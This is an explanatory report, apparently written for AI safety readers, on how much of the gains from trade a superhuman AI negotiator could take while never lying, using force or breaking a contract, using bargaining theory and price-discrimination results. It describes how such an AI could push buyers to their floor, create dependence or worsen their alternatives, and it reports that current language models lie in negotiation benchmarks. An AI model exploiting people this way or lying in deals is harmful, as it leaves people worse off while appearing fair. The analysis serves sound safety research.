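# How much of the gains from trade a superhuman AI negotiator could take without lying or breaking a contract

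## What is divided in a trade, and what does a formally fair exchange rule out?

When a good is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, trading it creates a gain that the two can have only by agreeing. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how they divide that gain. Laws against force, fraud and breach of contract restrict how people may reach a deal, but leave the division almost entirely to them. This is usually tolerable between people of roughly similar ability. The outcome is less clear when one party is an artificial intelligence that obeys all these laws but plans and predicts far better than the other.

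Suppose a shop is selling a secondhand bicycle. The seller would accept at least 60 dollars, and a buyer would pay at most 100. These two figures are the parties' reservation prices. The difference of 40 dollars is the surplus, the total gain from the trade. The surplus is the same at every price between 60 and 100, and the price determines how the parties split it. A party's surplus share is the fraction of the 40 dollars it receives.

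| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 98 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

All three deals are equally voluntary and equally efficient, since both sides prefer each deal to no deal and the bicycle always goes to the person who values it more. Contract law mostly treats them alike too. Courts traditionally do not ask whether someone made a good or bad deal, according to LibreTexts' *Legal Sufficiency*. In *Batsakis v. Demotsis*, the principal case in CALI's casebook chapter *Adequacy Doctrine*, the court enforced a woman's promise to pay although she complained that she had received too little in return.

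Reservation prices depend partly on what is available elsewhere. A party's outside option is the best it can get by walking away from this deal. So far nobody else sells a comparable bicycle, so the buyer gains nothing by walking away. If a dealer across town sells the same model for 90, she will not pay this seller more than 90, however much she likes it, and a deal at 98 is no longer possible. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the two parties get if they reach no deal. With the dealer in town, it is 0 for the seller and 10 for the buyer.

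### Nash's solution and the weights

Nothing so far picks out a price. The most natural model of the problem has two players who simultaneously name the share they want and who both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that in this game 50-50 is an equilibrium, but so are 70-30, 80-20 and infinitely many other splits. (In an equilibrium neither player would gain by changing their demand, given the other's. Against someone certain to insist on 80 percent, the best reply is to ask for 20.)

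The mathematician John Nash reached a single answer by assuming more. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two highly rational bargainers who know each other's preferences and are equal in bargaining skill, and sets out conditions that a solution should satisfy. In Rasmusen's summary there are four:

- No other agreement would make both parties better off.
- Swapping the labels on the two players does not change the solution.
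- The units in which each party measures its payoff do not matter.
- Removing possible agreements other than the chosen one leaves the choice as it was.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. For the bicycle, with no dealer in town, that product is (price − 60) × (100 − price). It is 76 at a price of 62 or 98, and reaches its maximum of 400 at a price of 80, where each party gains 20. Nash shows that when the parties bargain over money, each ends up with the same profit in money.

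The even split comes from the second condition, symmetry, which in Nash's own reading expresses equality of bargaining skill. This is plainly the assumption to drop if one bargainer is far more capable than the other. Economists drop it by giving each party's gain a weight. Write u₁ and u₂ for what the parties get from a deal, d₁ and d₂ for what they get without one, and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, for the first party's bargaining power. The weighted solution maximises

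(u₁ − d₁)ᵃ × (u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵃ

If the bicycle's seller has weight *a*, the maximum is where *a* / (price − 60) = (1 − *a*) / (100 − price), which gives a price of 60 + 40*a*. The price is again 80 at a weight of 0.5, rises to 98 at 0.95, and approaches 100 as the weight approaches 1.

In the example, the weight is just the seller's share of the surplus under another name, and the theorist chooses it, so it doesn't explain the split. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses the weighted formula to model a bargain between humanity and AI, and lets the weight stand for advantages such as patience, commitment and speed of action. Mohseni acknowledges that the model assumes, and does not show, that the weight grows with the AI's capability. A reason to believe this has to come from models of the bargaining process itself, such as those in which the two sides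 take turns making offers.

Such models also show that having an outside option need not improve the price its holder gets. If the dealer's price of 90 is put into Nash's formula as part of the disagreement point, the price of the bicycle falls from 80 to 75, because the buyer now starts from a gain of 10. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reports a different result for equally patient bargainers who may quit after refusing an offer. If there is little delay between offers, the price stays at about 80, because the seller knows that a buyer who can have the bicycle for 80 would gain nothing by leaving to pay 90. The option matters only if the dealer charges less than 80, and then the seller just matches the dealer's price. With the dealer at 70, the price is 70, whereas Nash's formula would give 65. In this model, an outside option only protects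 its holder from deals worse than the option itself. The dealer's price of 90 would therefore still help a buyer facing a seller strong enough to get 98.

A party that gets a small share of the surplus can still gain a lot if the surplus is large. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models negotiate business-school cases, separates value creation, which enlarges the total, from value claiming, which moves shares of it between the parties. Suppose an AI seller notices that the buyer also needs regular servicing and offers a package that raises the surplus from 40 to 100. If the seller keeps three quarters, the buyer gets 25, which is more than the 20 she would have had from an even split of the original surplus. Evidence that AI takes most of the surplus therefore does not by itself show that it makes anyone poorer.

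### What the AI may and may not do

Here, an exchange is formally fair if both sides agree to it and neither uses force, makes a false statement or breaks a contract. The AI always follows these rules, so it never seizes or damages anything, or threatens to. The ban on false statements also rules out much of what people say when they haggle. The AI cannot invent a rival customer, or claim that it would lose money below 90 when it would accept 60. Current language models do make such false statements. Zhu and colleagues found lie rates of about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 34 percent for GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, but rates below 10 percent for some of xAI's models.

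The same AI may do the following:

- stay silent about its own reservation price, about what it has worked out regarding the buyer, and about the goods, wherever no contract obliges it to speak;
- wait for as long as it likes, or decline to sell;
- choose which terms to propose, including the duration, the exclusions and the penalties;
- offer each buyer a different price, based on whatever it knows about that buyer.

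Merchants ordinarily have all of these freedoms, and a law that abolished them would end most commerce. They are tolerable partly because human merchants are not very good at using them. A bicycle seller guesses the most the buyer would pay, which is 100, from her shoes and accent, and is often badly wrong. The definition of formal fairness does not address how much the same freedoms would be worth to a party that guesses well, never tires and drafts a contract in a second.

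### Boundaries and the disagreement point

The question arises in AI safety because some researchers hope that a short list of prohibitions would be enough, at least for the first very powerful systems. Giving an AI the whole of human values looks extremely hard, and it might be easier to specify only what it must not do to people. *Safety First*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this idea the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", which holds that safety can be specified separately from full alignment. The hypothesis comes from David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, and *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects his statements of it. He would define safe conduct largely as not violating people's boundaries. In one version, a "night watchman" AI ensures basic security for its citizens and does nothing else, after which everyone may have their own AI.

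Other proposals rely on contracts. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues for a social contract between humans and AI agents. The contract would keep human society stable, because AI agents depend on that society for power grids, supply chains and legal institutions. Mohseni discusses a related argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, that giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property would make repeated, mutually beneficial trade with humans possible. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from humans.

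A rule against crossing boundaries does not distinguish a sale at 62 from a sale at 98, since the buyer consents to both. The night watchman in Davidad's proposal also counts how far each citizen falls short of baseline access to natural resources. That clause seems unnecessary unless a person could end up with too little even when nobody had violated their boundaries.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch connected boundaries to bargaining. His *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard, a firewall, or a national border. Standard bargaining solutions treat the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't reach a deal, as a constant. Critch objects that it can depend on what happened during the negotiation. If a business partner makes an unacceptable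 threat, the other party may go to the police instead of simply going home. So the disagreement point is fixed only where something protects it, and the parties need a safe place to walk away to, which for many people in many situations is their home.

On Critch's view, then, finding the disagreement point requires asking what protections exist before the talks begin. If there is a strong physical barrier, each side can withdraw behind it and use its own resources. If the barrier is weak, a social convention may still protect it. If there is no such convention, one can ask whether the parties, before knowing which side they would be on, would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries. Critch treats it as uncontroversial that bargaining depends on a protected fallback, but offers this way of finding the fallback only as a research idea, which seems the right degree of confidence for each.

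Nash's 1950 model assumes that nothing one party does without the other's consent can affect the other's well-being. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where threats play a role. A ban on force restores only part of the 1950 assumption, because an AI that never threatens anyone can still buy, sell and hire elsewhere, and its dealings with third parties can change the alternatives the buyer has if she walks away.

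### The floor under consent, and three ways through it

The usual defence of voluntary exchange, as Econlib puts it, is that both parties enter it because each expects to gain. This seems to guarantee that nobody accepts less than their outside option. If that holds, the buyer refuses a price of 101, and the worst price she can face is 100, which leaves her exactly as well off as if she had walked away. The most the seller can take is the whole surplus of 40. Even an AI that captured the whole surplus in every trade would then leave nobody worse off than their outside option.

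The floor can fail if the person misjudges the deal, becomes dependent on the supplier, or finds that their outside option has worsened. These failures matter more than an uneven split because the person can then lose more than the surplus. The rest of the report covers how a stronger party pushes a weaker one down to the floor, and how each of these failures happens.

A buyer can consent to a trade that harms her if she misjudges what the goods are worth to her. Suppose she believes the bicycle is worth 100 to her, but the frame is worn and its true worth to her is 70. The seller knows this, says nothing false, and sells at 98. The surplus was only 10, yet the seller gains 38 and the buyer loses 28, because she consented based on what she expected. Econlib's answer is that people repeat an exchange or refuse it next time depending on whether their expectation proved correct. That is a fair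 point about frequent purchases such as bread, but it applies much less to a pension or any other purchase that people make once and whose results take decades to appear.

A buyer can become dependent on a seller even if she made no mistake about the first purchase taken on its own. Suppose she pays a reasonable 80 for a sound electric bicycle whose battery only this seller makes, and no contract fixes the price of a replacement. When the battery dies early, the bicycle is worth nothing to her without a new one and 100 with it, so she would pay up to 100 for the battery. At a price of 95, she consents again and gains 5 compared with refusing. She has now paid 175 in total for something worth little more than 100 to her. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes the same pattern in whole societies. He argues that efficient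 trade can erode a group's ability to survive when others turn against it, and cites the dependence of American military supply chains on Chinese production.

Finally, the buyer's alternative can get worse without her doing anything. Suppose that before the AI arrived, the dealer sold the bicycle for 70, which gave the buyer a gain of 30. The AI then honestly offers the dealer's landlord a higher rent, and the dealer closes. Now the buyer pays the AI 98 and gains 2. She is right to accept, since refusing would leave her with nothing, but she is 28 worse off than before the AI arrived. Mohseni distinguishes the disagreement point from the no-interaction baseline, which is each party's situation in the absence of the other. Bargaining guarantees only the disagreement point. When that has fallen below the baseline, an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and welcome to both sides and still leave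 the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met.

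## How do patience and commitment decide who gets the surplus?

Haggling takes time, and delay rarely hurts both sides equally. Economists measure its effect on each side with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one dollar received one period later. To someone with a discount factor of 0.90, a gain of 40 dollars in the next round of talks is worth 36 dollars now. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that if two rational bargainers know the size of the surplus and each other's discount factors, the discount factors largely determine how they split it. Nash's formula leaves the theorist to choose the bargaining weight, and Rubinstein's model gives a reason for choosing a particular one.

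### Rubinstein's alternating offers

One party proposes a split. If the other accepts, they have a deal. If it refuses, a period passes and it makes its own proposal. They continue alternating with no limit on the number of rounds, and neither has to stand by an earlier offer.

*Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) shows that ordinary equilibrium reasoning allows any split of the surplus, provided both parties insist on it in every round. But a party can sometimes do better by giving in. A buyer who expects half of the surplus tomorrow, and whose discount factor is 0.90, does better to accept 46 percent today, because waiting is worth only 45 percent to her. Rubinstein therefore kept only those plans that remain in a party's interest at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. This requirement, called subgame perfection, leaves exactly one split.

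Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the discount factors of the first and second party. Let *x* be the share the first party gets when it proposes, and *y* the share the second party gets when it proposes.

- If the second party refuses, it proposes in the next round and gets *y*, which is worth δ₂*y* today. The first party has to offer that much and no more, so *x* = 1 − δ₂*y*.
- The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*.
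- Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

These steps assume that a party gets the same share every time it proposes. Ray's proof avoids this assumption by applying the same argument to the highest and lowest shares a party could get across all equilibria, and showing that they are equal.

Suppose the bicycle's seller is an AI with a discount factor of 0.99, and the buyer has a discount factor of 0.90. If the seller proposes first, it gets 0.10 / 0.109, or about 92 percent of the surplus, at a price of 96.70 dollars, and the buyer accepts at once. If the buyer proposes first, the seller still gets about 91 percent.

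The advantage of going first shrinks to zero as offers become more frequent. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rates at which delay reduces the value of a gain to each party. Binmore and colleagues give the first party's share in the limit as r₂ / (r₁ + r₂), so each side's share is proportional to the other side's impatience. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a seller ten times as patient as the buyer always gets ten elevenths. To get 99 percent, the seller would have to be 99 times as patient.

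In a variant that Binmore and colleagues describe, each round of talks costs each party a fixed sum instead of a fraction of the gain. The party with the lower cost gets the entire surplus if it proposes first. If the other party proposes first, that party keeps only an amount equal to its opponent's cost for one round. Another round costs an AI perhaps a fraction of a cent, while a person spends some minutes of her evening on it. But the model gives the same result even when the costs are almost equal, which is a reason to distrust it as a forecast.

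Speed also affects the split. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, point out that in Rubinstein's model a party's effective impatience is its discount rate multiplied by the time between its refusal and the other side's chance to answer its counter-offer. Suppose an AI drafts and reads offers in a second, while a person needs an hour to draft one and ten minutes to read one. Refusing an offer then delays the AI by about ten minutes and the person by about an hour, so the AI gets roughly 86 percent of the surplus even if both have the same discount rate. Abreu and Gul regard this sensitivity to procedure as a weakness of the theory.

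### Would an AI be the patient party?

An AI does not get tired or hungry, and it can hold thousands of conversations at once, so one slow negotiation need not delay the others. A person, by contrast, may need the money by Friday. An operator can also instruct a language model to bargain patiently, as experimenters have done.

On the other hand, an AI or its owner may have a very profitable use for money now. Suppose the owner can double its capital in a year by buying computing hardware, while the person it is bargaining with has savings that earn 5 percent. If those returns set their discount rates, the AI is about fourteen times as impatient as the person and gets only about 7 percent of the surplus. Better planning and prediction do not change this. As far as patience is concerned, a very capable system with a profitable use for every dollar could be a weaker bargainer than a simple program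 with no other use for the money.

Patience also matters less when the parties have another reason to hurry. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares time preference with the risk that negotiations break down. When both sides mainly fear breakdown, their bargaining power becomes more equal. In a later survey, Binmore and colleagues give a party's power as 1 / (λ + r), where λ is the rate at which talks collapse and r is the party's discount rate. With discount rates of 1 and 10 percent a day and no risk of collapse, the patient party gets 91 percent of the surplus. If there is also a 10 percent daily risk that talks collapse and leave both parties with nothing, the patient party's share falls to about 65 percent.

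Risk aversion also affects the split, and Rasmusen notes that the more risk-averse player receives less. A firm whose AI makes thousands of sales loses little when one fails, but someone bargaining over her only job offer has much more at stake. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of her gain, and the AI maximizes average profit, Nash's formula gives her a third of the surplus. The AI's advantage here comes from operating at scale, so a large human-run company has it too.

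Rasmusen's own model has an effect in the opposite direction. Each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but makes breakdown more likely. The party with the larger share has more to lose from breakdown, so it has less reason to push further. This leads otherwise identical bargainers to an even split. At a price of 96.70, the AI seller would lose 36.70 if the talks failed and the buyer would lose only 3.30, so the buyer can risk being tougher.

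### Why an outside option works as a floor

When the AI seller is more patient than the buyer, the dealer across town who charges 90 does affect the price. The AI would otherwise get 96.70, but it has to come down to 90 to keep the buyer. The same dealer made no difference when the bargainers were equally patient, because an alternative changes the split only if it is worth more to its holder than the share she would get by continuing to bargain. Economists call this the outside-option principle.

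Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticise economists for naively treating outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. In their laboratory test, the outside option principle predicted outcomes better than that approach did. This is encouraging for limiting what an AI could take, because even a more patient seller cannot get more than the dealer's price.

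The principle depends on when people can walk out. It holds if a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve its terms. Binmore and colleagues report that Avner Shaked found several equilibria when a party can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as traders can when they make binding deals quickly over the telephone. That party can then threaten to leave if its offer is refused, and the other side believes the threat in only some of the equilibria. Software that closes deals in milliseconds seems closer to the telephone case.

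### Commitment and the cost of backing down

Rubinstein's bargainers can always change their minds. The economist Thomas Schelling thought, in work from 1956 and 1960, that bargaining was mostly a struggle to make oneself unable to back down. Suppose the bicycle seller bets a friend 50 dollars that he will not sell for less than 98, and shows the buyer the signed bet. Selling at 97 would now gain him 37 on the bicycle but lose him 50 on the bet, so he will refuse. Without lying or using force, he has left the buyer to choose between 98 and nothing, however patient she is.

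Schelling also stressed that such commitments are hard to make in practice, and Binmore and colleagues share his doubts. An opponent can dismiss talk of a final offer as bluster unless carrying out the threat would be in the speaker's interest.

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, turns Schelling's examples into a model. Both parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, each party decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves. Backing down carries an extra penalty that grows with the amount conceded. If both stick, they start again a period later. A higher penalty helps the bargainer who faces it, because it makes sticking believable. When the penalties are very high, and the parties never settle into a pattern that both would want to renegotiate, the model yields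 a single split, which depends on their discount factors and on how their penalties compare.

The model also gives a reason not to demand everything: an opponent may back down from a moderate demand, but does best by holding firm against an extreme one. Binmore and colleagues cite a related model by Vincent Crawford in which both sides may commit to incompatible demands, causing the trade to fail. Raising the penalty for backing down does not necessarily make such failures rarer.

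### A reputation for stubbornness

Commitment can shape a deal even when neither party has shown that it is committed. Abreu and Gul suppose that each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type, which demands a particular share and never accepts less. A normal party can pretend to be stubborn by repeating the same demand. If the opening demands conflict, each party waits for the other to give in, and the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be genuinely stubborn.

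In equilibrium, each side gives in at a rate just high enough to keep the other willing to wait. Both sides must also become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn. The party that would otherwise take longer to establish a reputation for stubbornness therefore gives in at the very start with some probability.

Suppose the AI demands 80 percent of the surplus and has a discount rate of 1 percent a day, while the buyer demands 60 percent and has a discount rate of 10 percent a day. Each has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, meaning that it will never accept less than it demanded. By Abreu and Gul's formulas, the AI needs 92 days to establish a reputation for stubbornness and the buyer needs 461, so the buyer gives in immediately with a probability of about 97 percent. If the two are equally patient and both demand 70 percent, but the AI has a 10 percent chance of being stubborn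 and the buyer a 1 percent chance, the buyer gives in immediately with a probability of 90 percent. In both examples, the buyer usually gives in because the AI might be stubborn, even though it probably isn't.

The same process is wasteful between equals. If both demand 80 percent and are otherwise alike, each can expect only 20 percent, and the delay destroys more than half of the surplus. The delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, provided that stubborn types with many different demands are possible. The shares then return to Rubinstein's, in inverse proportion to the parties' discount rates, but the speed of counter-offers no longer matters once both sides can make offers often. An advantage from patience is therefore better supported than one from quick replies.

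### What would make an AI's commitment credible?

A human seller who says he cannot go any lower can offer little proof, but an AI seller could show its code. A language model might handle the negotiation while a few lines of ordinary software reject every price below 98, and the buyer or her own software could read those lines quickly. She would also need assurance that this code is actually running and that nobody will replace it after she refuses the offer. Inspecting the language model itself would help much less, since its numerical parameters do not contain a minimum price in any readable form.

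The firm that deploys the AI can provide some of this assurance by giving it no authority to make exceptions, just as a shop assistant may have no authority to discount. The firm could change the rule, but if it sells often, it has a reason not to. Suppose it gains 20 dollars by selling to one stubborn buyer at 80 instead of losing the sale. If the next thousand buyers hear of this and also pay 80 instead of 98, the concession costs the firm 18,000 dollars. A person selling her only bicycle has no comparable reason to hold out. The effect depends on buyers learning what others paid, so an AI that negotiates in private loses less money by making exceptions, but its refusals are also less believable.

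The rules of formally fair exchange help the AI here too, because buyers who know that it never makes false statements can believe it when it says its operator has ruled out any price below 98. It can't bluff about this, although it may still repeat a demand without explaining why. A buyer can ask whether it can accept less, and a refusal to answer would be informative. She might also make a commitment of her own, such as refusing very uneven offers.

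### The Coase conjecture

So far both sides have known how much the bicycle is worth to the other. A seller that does not know how much the buyer values it can lose most of its power if it cannot commit, even if it is the only seller and makes all the offers. Coase (1972) proposed this in *Durability and Monopoly* for goods that people buy once and keep. His example, which VoxEU retells, is a monopolist who owns all the land in the United States. It would like to sell some at a high price and hold back the rest. But after the first sales, it gains by selling more at a lower price, and buyers who expect this will wait.

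Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, give a simple example. Half of the buyers value a good at 3 and half at 1, production costs nothing, and everyone's discount factor is 0.5. A seller that could commit to a price would charge 3 forever and earn 3 from each pair of buyers, one of each kind. Without commitment, it will drop the price to 1 once the high-value buyers have bought. A high-value buyer who waits for that price gains 2 one period later, which is worth 1 today, so she pays at most 2 now. The seller therefore charges 2 and then 1, and earns 2.5 per pair in present value.

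Shorter intervals between offers bring the discount factor closer to 1. The same calculation then gives:

| Discount factor per period | Opening price | Revenue per pair of buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 2.01 |
| Any, with commitment | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The price falls towards the lowest value any buyer places on the good. If those values go all the way down to the cost of production, the seller can lose nearly all its profit. In an example with values spread evenly from zero upwards and a discount factor of 0.99, the opening price is about 9 percent of the highest value, and profit is less than a fifth of what the seller would earn by committing to a price. The same analysis applies to a seller facing one buyer of unknown value. An AI that can revise its price every second is therefore worse off than a slow seller if buyers know it will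 do so.

This result holds only if buyers foresee later prices correctly, which is a lot to ask of people facing a superhuman seller, and buy only once. Gul and colleagues also assume stationary behaviour, meaning that buyers' decisions do not depend on earlier prices. Binmore and colleagues think the result relies too heavily on this assumption, since it makes beliefs insensitive to what has happened. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, drop the assumption and prove that, as offers become frequent, the seller can earn anything between zero and the full monopoly profit. A seller has a reason to cut prices slowly if it would lose its reputation for high prices by cutting them early.

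A seller can recover the power in simpler ways. As the Experimental Economics Center (2006) explains, a monopolist earns more by renting out a durable good than by selling it. A seller can also promise to refund every customer the difference if it later charges anyone less. In the example, cutting the price from 3 to 1 would then bring in 1 from each new buyer and cost 2 in refunds to each earlier one, so the price stays at 3. The promise works best for a seller that everyone trusts to keep its contracts, and the AI in question always keeps them. Coase's result therefore looks like weak protection against it.

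Even the buyers' outside options can help the seller here. The buyer with the lowest value expects to gain nothing by waiting, because the price will never fall below what she would pay, so she leaves at once for any small gain elsewhere. The next-lowest buyer is then in the same position. With the lower-value buyers gone, the seller has little reason to cut its price.

The problem arises only because the seller cannot tell which buyers value the good at 3. If it could, it would charge them 3 and the others 1, and a high-value buyer who waited would be offered a price of 3 again.

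## How close can a seller come to charging each buyer the most they would pay?

A seller who knows a buyer's reservation price and can make her a final offer will charge her that price. When a seller does this with every buyer, economists call it perfect price discrimination. Everyone who values the good above its cost then buys it, so trade creates as much surplus as it can, and the seller keeps all of it. Usually, though, buyers know their own reservation prices and sellers have to guess. The gain a buyer keeps because of the seller's ignorance is called her information rent.

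Suppose a good costs nothing to produce, and equal numbers of buyers value it at 1, 2 and 3. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, a price of 1 earns an average of 1 across all buyers. A price of 2 loses a third of the buyers but raises the average to 4/3, and a price of 3 lowers it back to 1, so the seller charges 2. Buyers who value the good at 3 then gain 1 each, or 1/3 averaged across all buyers, and those who value it at 1 don't buy. A seller who could tell the buyers apart would charge them 1, 2 and 3, earn an average of 2, and leave them with no surplus.

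Perfect price discrimination, or charging each buyer the most they would pay, requires a seller to know that amount and to have the power to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Most shops have this power because they post their prices and don't haggle. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, both sides know each other's reservation prices but still divide the surplus, because either can refuse an offer and make a counter-offer.

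### Who sorts the buyers

A seller can also sort buyers into groups and charge each group its own price, as cinemas do with students and pensioners. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every division of the surplus that such sorting can produce when there is only one seller. Let π\* be the seller's profit with a single price, and *w* the total surplus if everyone buys. Some way of sorting gives buyers a surplus of *u* and the seller a profit of π if and only if

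- *u* ≥ 0,
- π ≥ π\*, and
- *u* + π ≤ *w*.

It is easy to see why no outcome can break these conditions. Buyers never knowingly pay more than the good is worth to them, the seller can always ignore the groups and charge the old price, and nobody can divide more than the whole. The surprising part is that every combination within these limits is possible. (Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found a mistake in a secondary claim of the paper, but the theorem stands.) In the example, π\* is 4/3 and *w* is 2, which allows the following extremes:

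| Sorting | Seller's profit per buyer | Buyers' surplus per buyer | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one price of 2 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Every buyer separately | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Best for buyers | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Worst for buyers and seller | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Sorting buyers into groups can help the buyers. For example, a seller might face nine buyers, of whom three value the good at 1, three at 2 and three at 3. The best single price is 2, which earns the seller 12 and gives the buyers a combined gain of 3. Now suppose one group contains all three buyers who value the good at 1, one who values it at 2 and two who value it at 3. Prices of 1, 2 and 3 would each bring in 6 from this group, so the seller is willing to charge 1. The best price for the other three buyers is 2, which also brings in 6. The seller still earns 12, but everyone buys and the buyers' combined gain doubles to 6.

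So better data can help or hurt buyers, depending on who controls it. A marketplace that wants to attract buyers might sort them this way and tell its sellers only which group each buyer belongs to. Munagala, Shen and Xu (2024), in *The Limits of Interval-Regulated Price Discrimination*, show that an intermediary can often do something similar even when prices have to stay within a set range. But this works only if the seller knows nothing beyond the buyer's group. A seller that could work out each buyer's value would earn 2 per buyer instead of 4/3, and a very capable AI seller would have the means and a reason to do so.

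Using the theorem also requires knowing how many buyers place each value on the good, which regulators rarely know. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, assumes they know only the range of possible values, and asks which outcomes some market and some way of sorting buyers could produce. If values can lie anywhere between zero and *v*, and the seller earns π per buyer, then buyers gain at most π ln(*v*/π) on average. This limit is never more than *v*/e, or about 37 percent of the highest possible value. For example, if a good is worth at most 100 dollars and the seller earns 90 dollars per buyer, buyers gain at most 9.50 dollars on average. A regulator who knows only the range of values and the seller's profit can therefore calculate an upper limit on buyers' average gain, but no lower limit above zero.

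### Disguise

Buyers who expect individual prices have a reason to hide how much they would pay. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rich customer who buys the cheaper water bottle so that the shop will not think she is rich. In the paper's model, a seller sees a signal of how much each buyer values the product, and buyers can fake the signal at a cost.

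Suppose half the buyers value a good at 3 and half at 1, and a high-value buyer can pose as a low-value one at a cost of 0.5. Their formulas imply that half of the high-value buyers will do so. If any more did, the seller would stop believing the signal and charge everyone 3. The seller earns 1.5 per buyer, less any sales it loses through the faking, and it would have earned 1.5 with no data. It can earn about 1.63 by publicly committing to look at the data for only a quarter of its buyers, because buyers then no longer gain by faking.

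This protection depends on how well buyers can disguise what they would pay. Buying a cheaper water bottle may fool a shop that looks at one past purchase, but it is much less likely to fool a system that combines hundreds of details, especially if the buyer does not know which of them matter.

### When both sides have private information

Buyers usually do not know the least the seller would accept, either. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both reservation prices are private, no procedure can ensure that the parties trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. Their proof assumes that the two reservation prices are independent, that neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile, and that both take part voluntarily.

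The reason is that each side must receive some gain, called an information rent, to be honest about its limit, and the two rents add up to more than the surplus. Suppose the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum are each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 dollars. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average surplus would be 16.67 dollars per pair. One way to make both parties honest is to charge the buyer the seller's stated minimum and pay the seller the buyer's stated maximum. Neither can then gain by exaggerating, but each receives the whole surplus, so an outsider has to supply another 16.67 dollars per pair on average. The best procedure that needs no outside money creates an average surplus of 14.06 dollars, because it gives up every trade that would gain less than 25 dollars.

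This result would not apply to an AI that could work out the buyer's maximum. If an ordinary seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer in this example, the average surplus is 12.50, of which the seller gets 8.33 and the buyer 4.17. A seller that also knew the buyer's maximum would never lose a worthwhile sale by asking too much, so the average surplus would rise to 16.67, and all of it would go to the seller. If the buyer made the offers instead, the AI would still keep an average of 4.17 as an information rent, because the buyer would not know the lowest price it would accept.

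### Taking the whole surplus with side bets

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that a seller can sometimes take all the gains from trade without knowing what any buyer would pay. The method works when buyers' values are correlated, so that each buyer's value gives information about the others'.

Suppose a seller has two bicycles and would accept any price. Two buyers each value a bicycle at either 60 or 100 dollars, and their values match 80 percent of the time. The seller asks each buyer for her value and charges her that amount. A buyer who values the bicycle at 100 dollars could save 40 dollars by saying 60, so the seller attaches a bet to the lower answer. A buyer who says 60 receives 15 dollars if the other buyer also says 60, but pays an extra 60 dollars if the other says 100.

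For a buyer who values the bicycle at 60 dollars, the bet is fair: she wins 15 dollars four times out of five and loses 60 once. A buyer who values it at 100 thinks the other buyer will probably say 100, so the bet costs her 45 dollars on average, more than the 40 she would save by lying. Both therefore tell the truth, and the seller collects their full reservation prices. The general theorem requires that buyers with different values also have different beliefs about the other buyers, and that none of these beliefs is a weighted average of the others.

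The assumptions are fragile, however. If the two values match only 55 percent of the time, the bet has to pay at least 180 dollars and cost at least 220 to discourage lying, even though the bicycle may be worth only 60. Buyers must have that much money and be indifferent to risk. They must be unable to back out after hearing the other's answer, and unable to agree beforehand that both will say 60. They must also accept the seller's estimate of the odds. A superhuman AI might estimate the odds very well, but a buyer who cannot check the estimate has good reason to refuse the bet. Working out a buyer's value from what she says and does seems much more practical.

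### An experiment with individual prices

The best evidence on how closely a seller can use ordinary data to match prices to what each buyer would pay comes from ZipRecruiter, an American online recruitment service that charges employers a monthly fee. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran two pricing experiments there in 2015. In the first, they showed each of 7,867 prospective customers, mostly small firms, a price chosen at random from ten between $19 and $399. Raising the price from the standard $99 to $199 reduced sales by only about a quarter.

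Dubé and Misra then trained a statistical model to predict how each firm would respond to price from the answers it gave at registration, such as its location, the type of job and the benefits it offered. Using the model, they estimated that the best single price was 327 dollars and that the best individual prices ranged from 126 to 6,292 dollars, with a median of 277.

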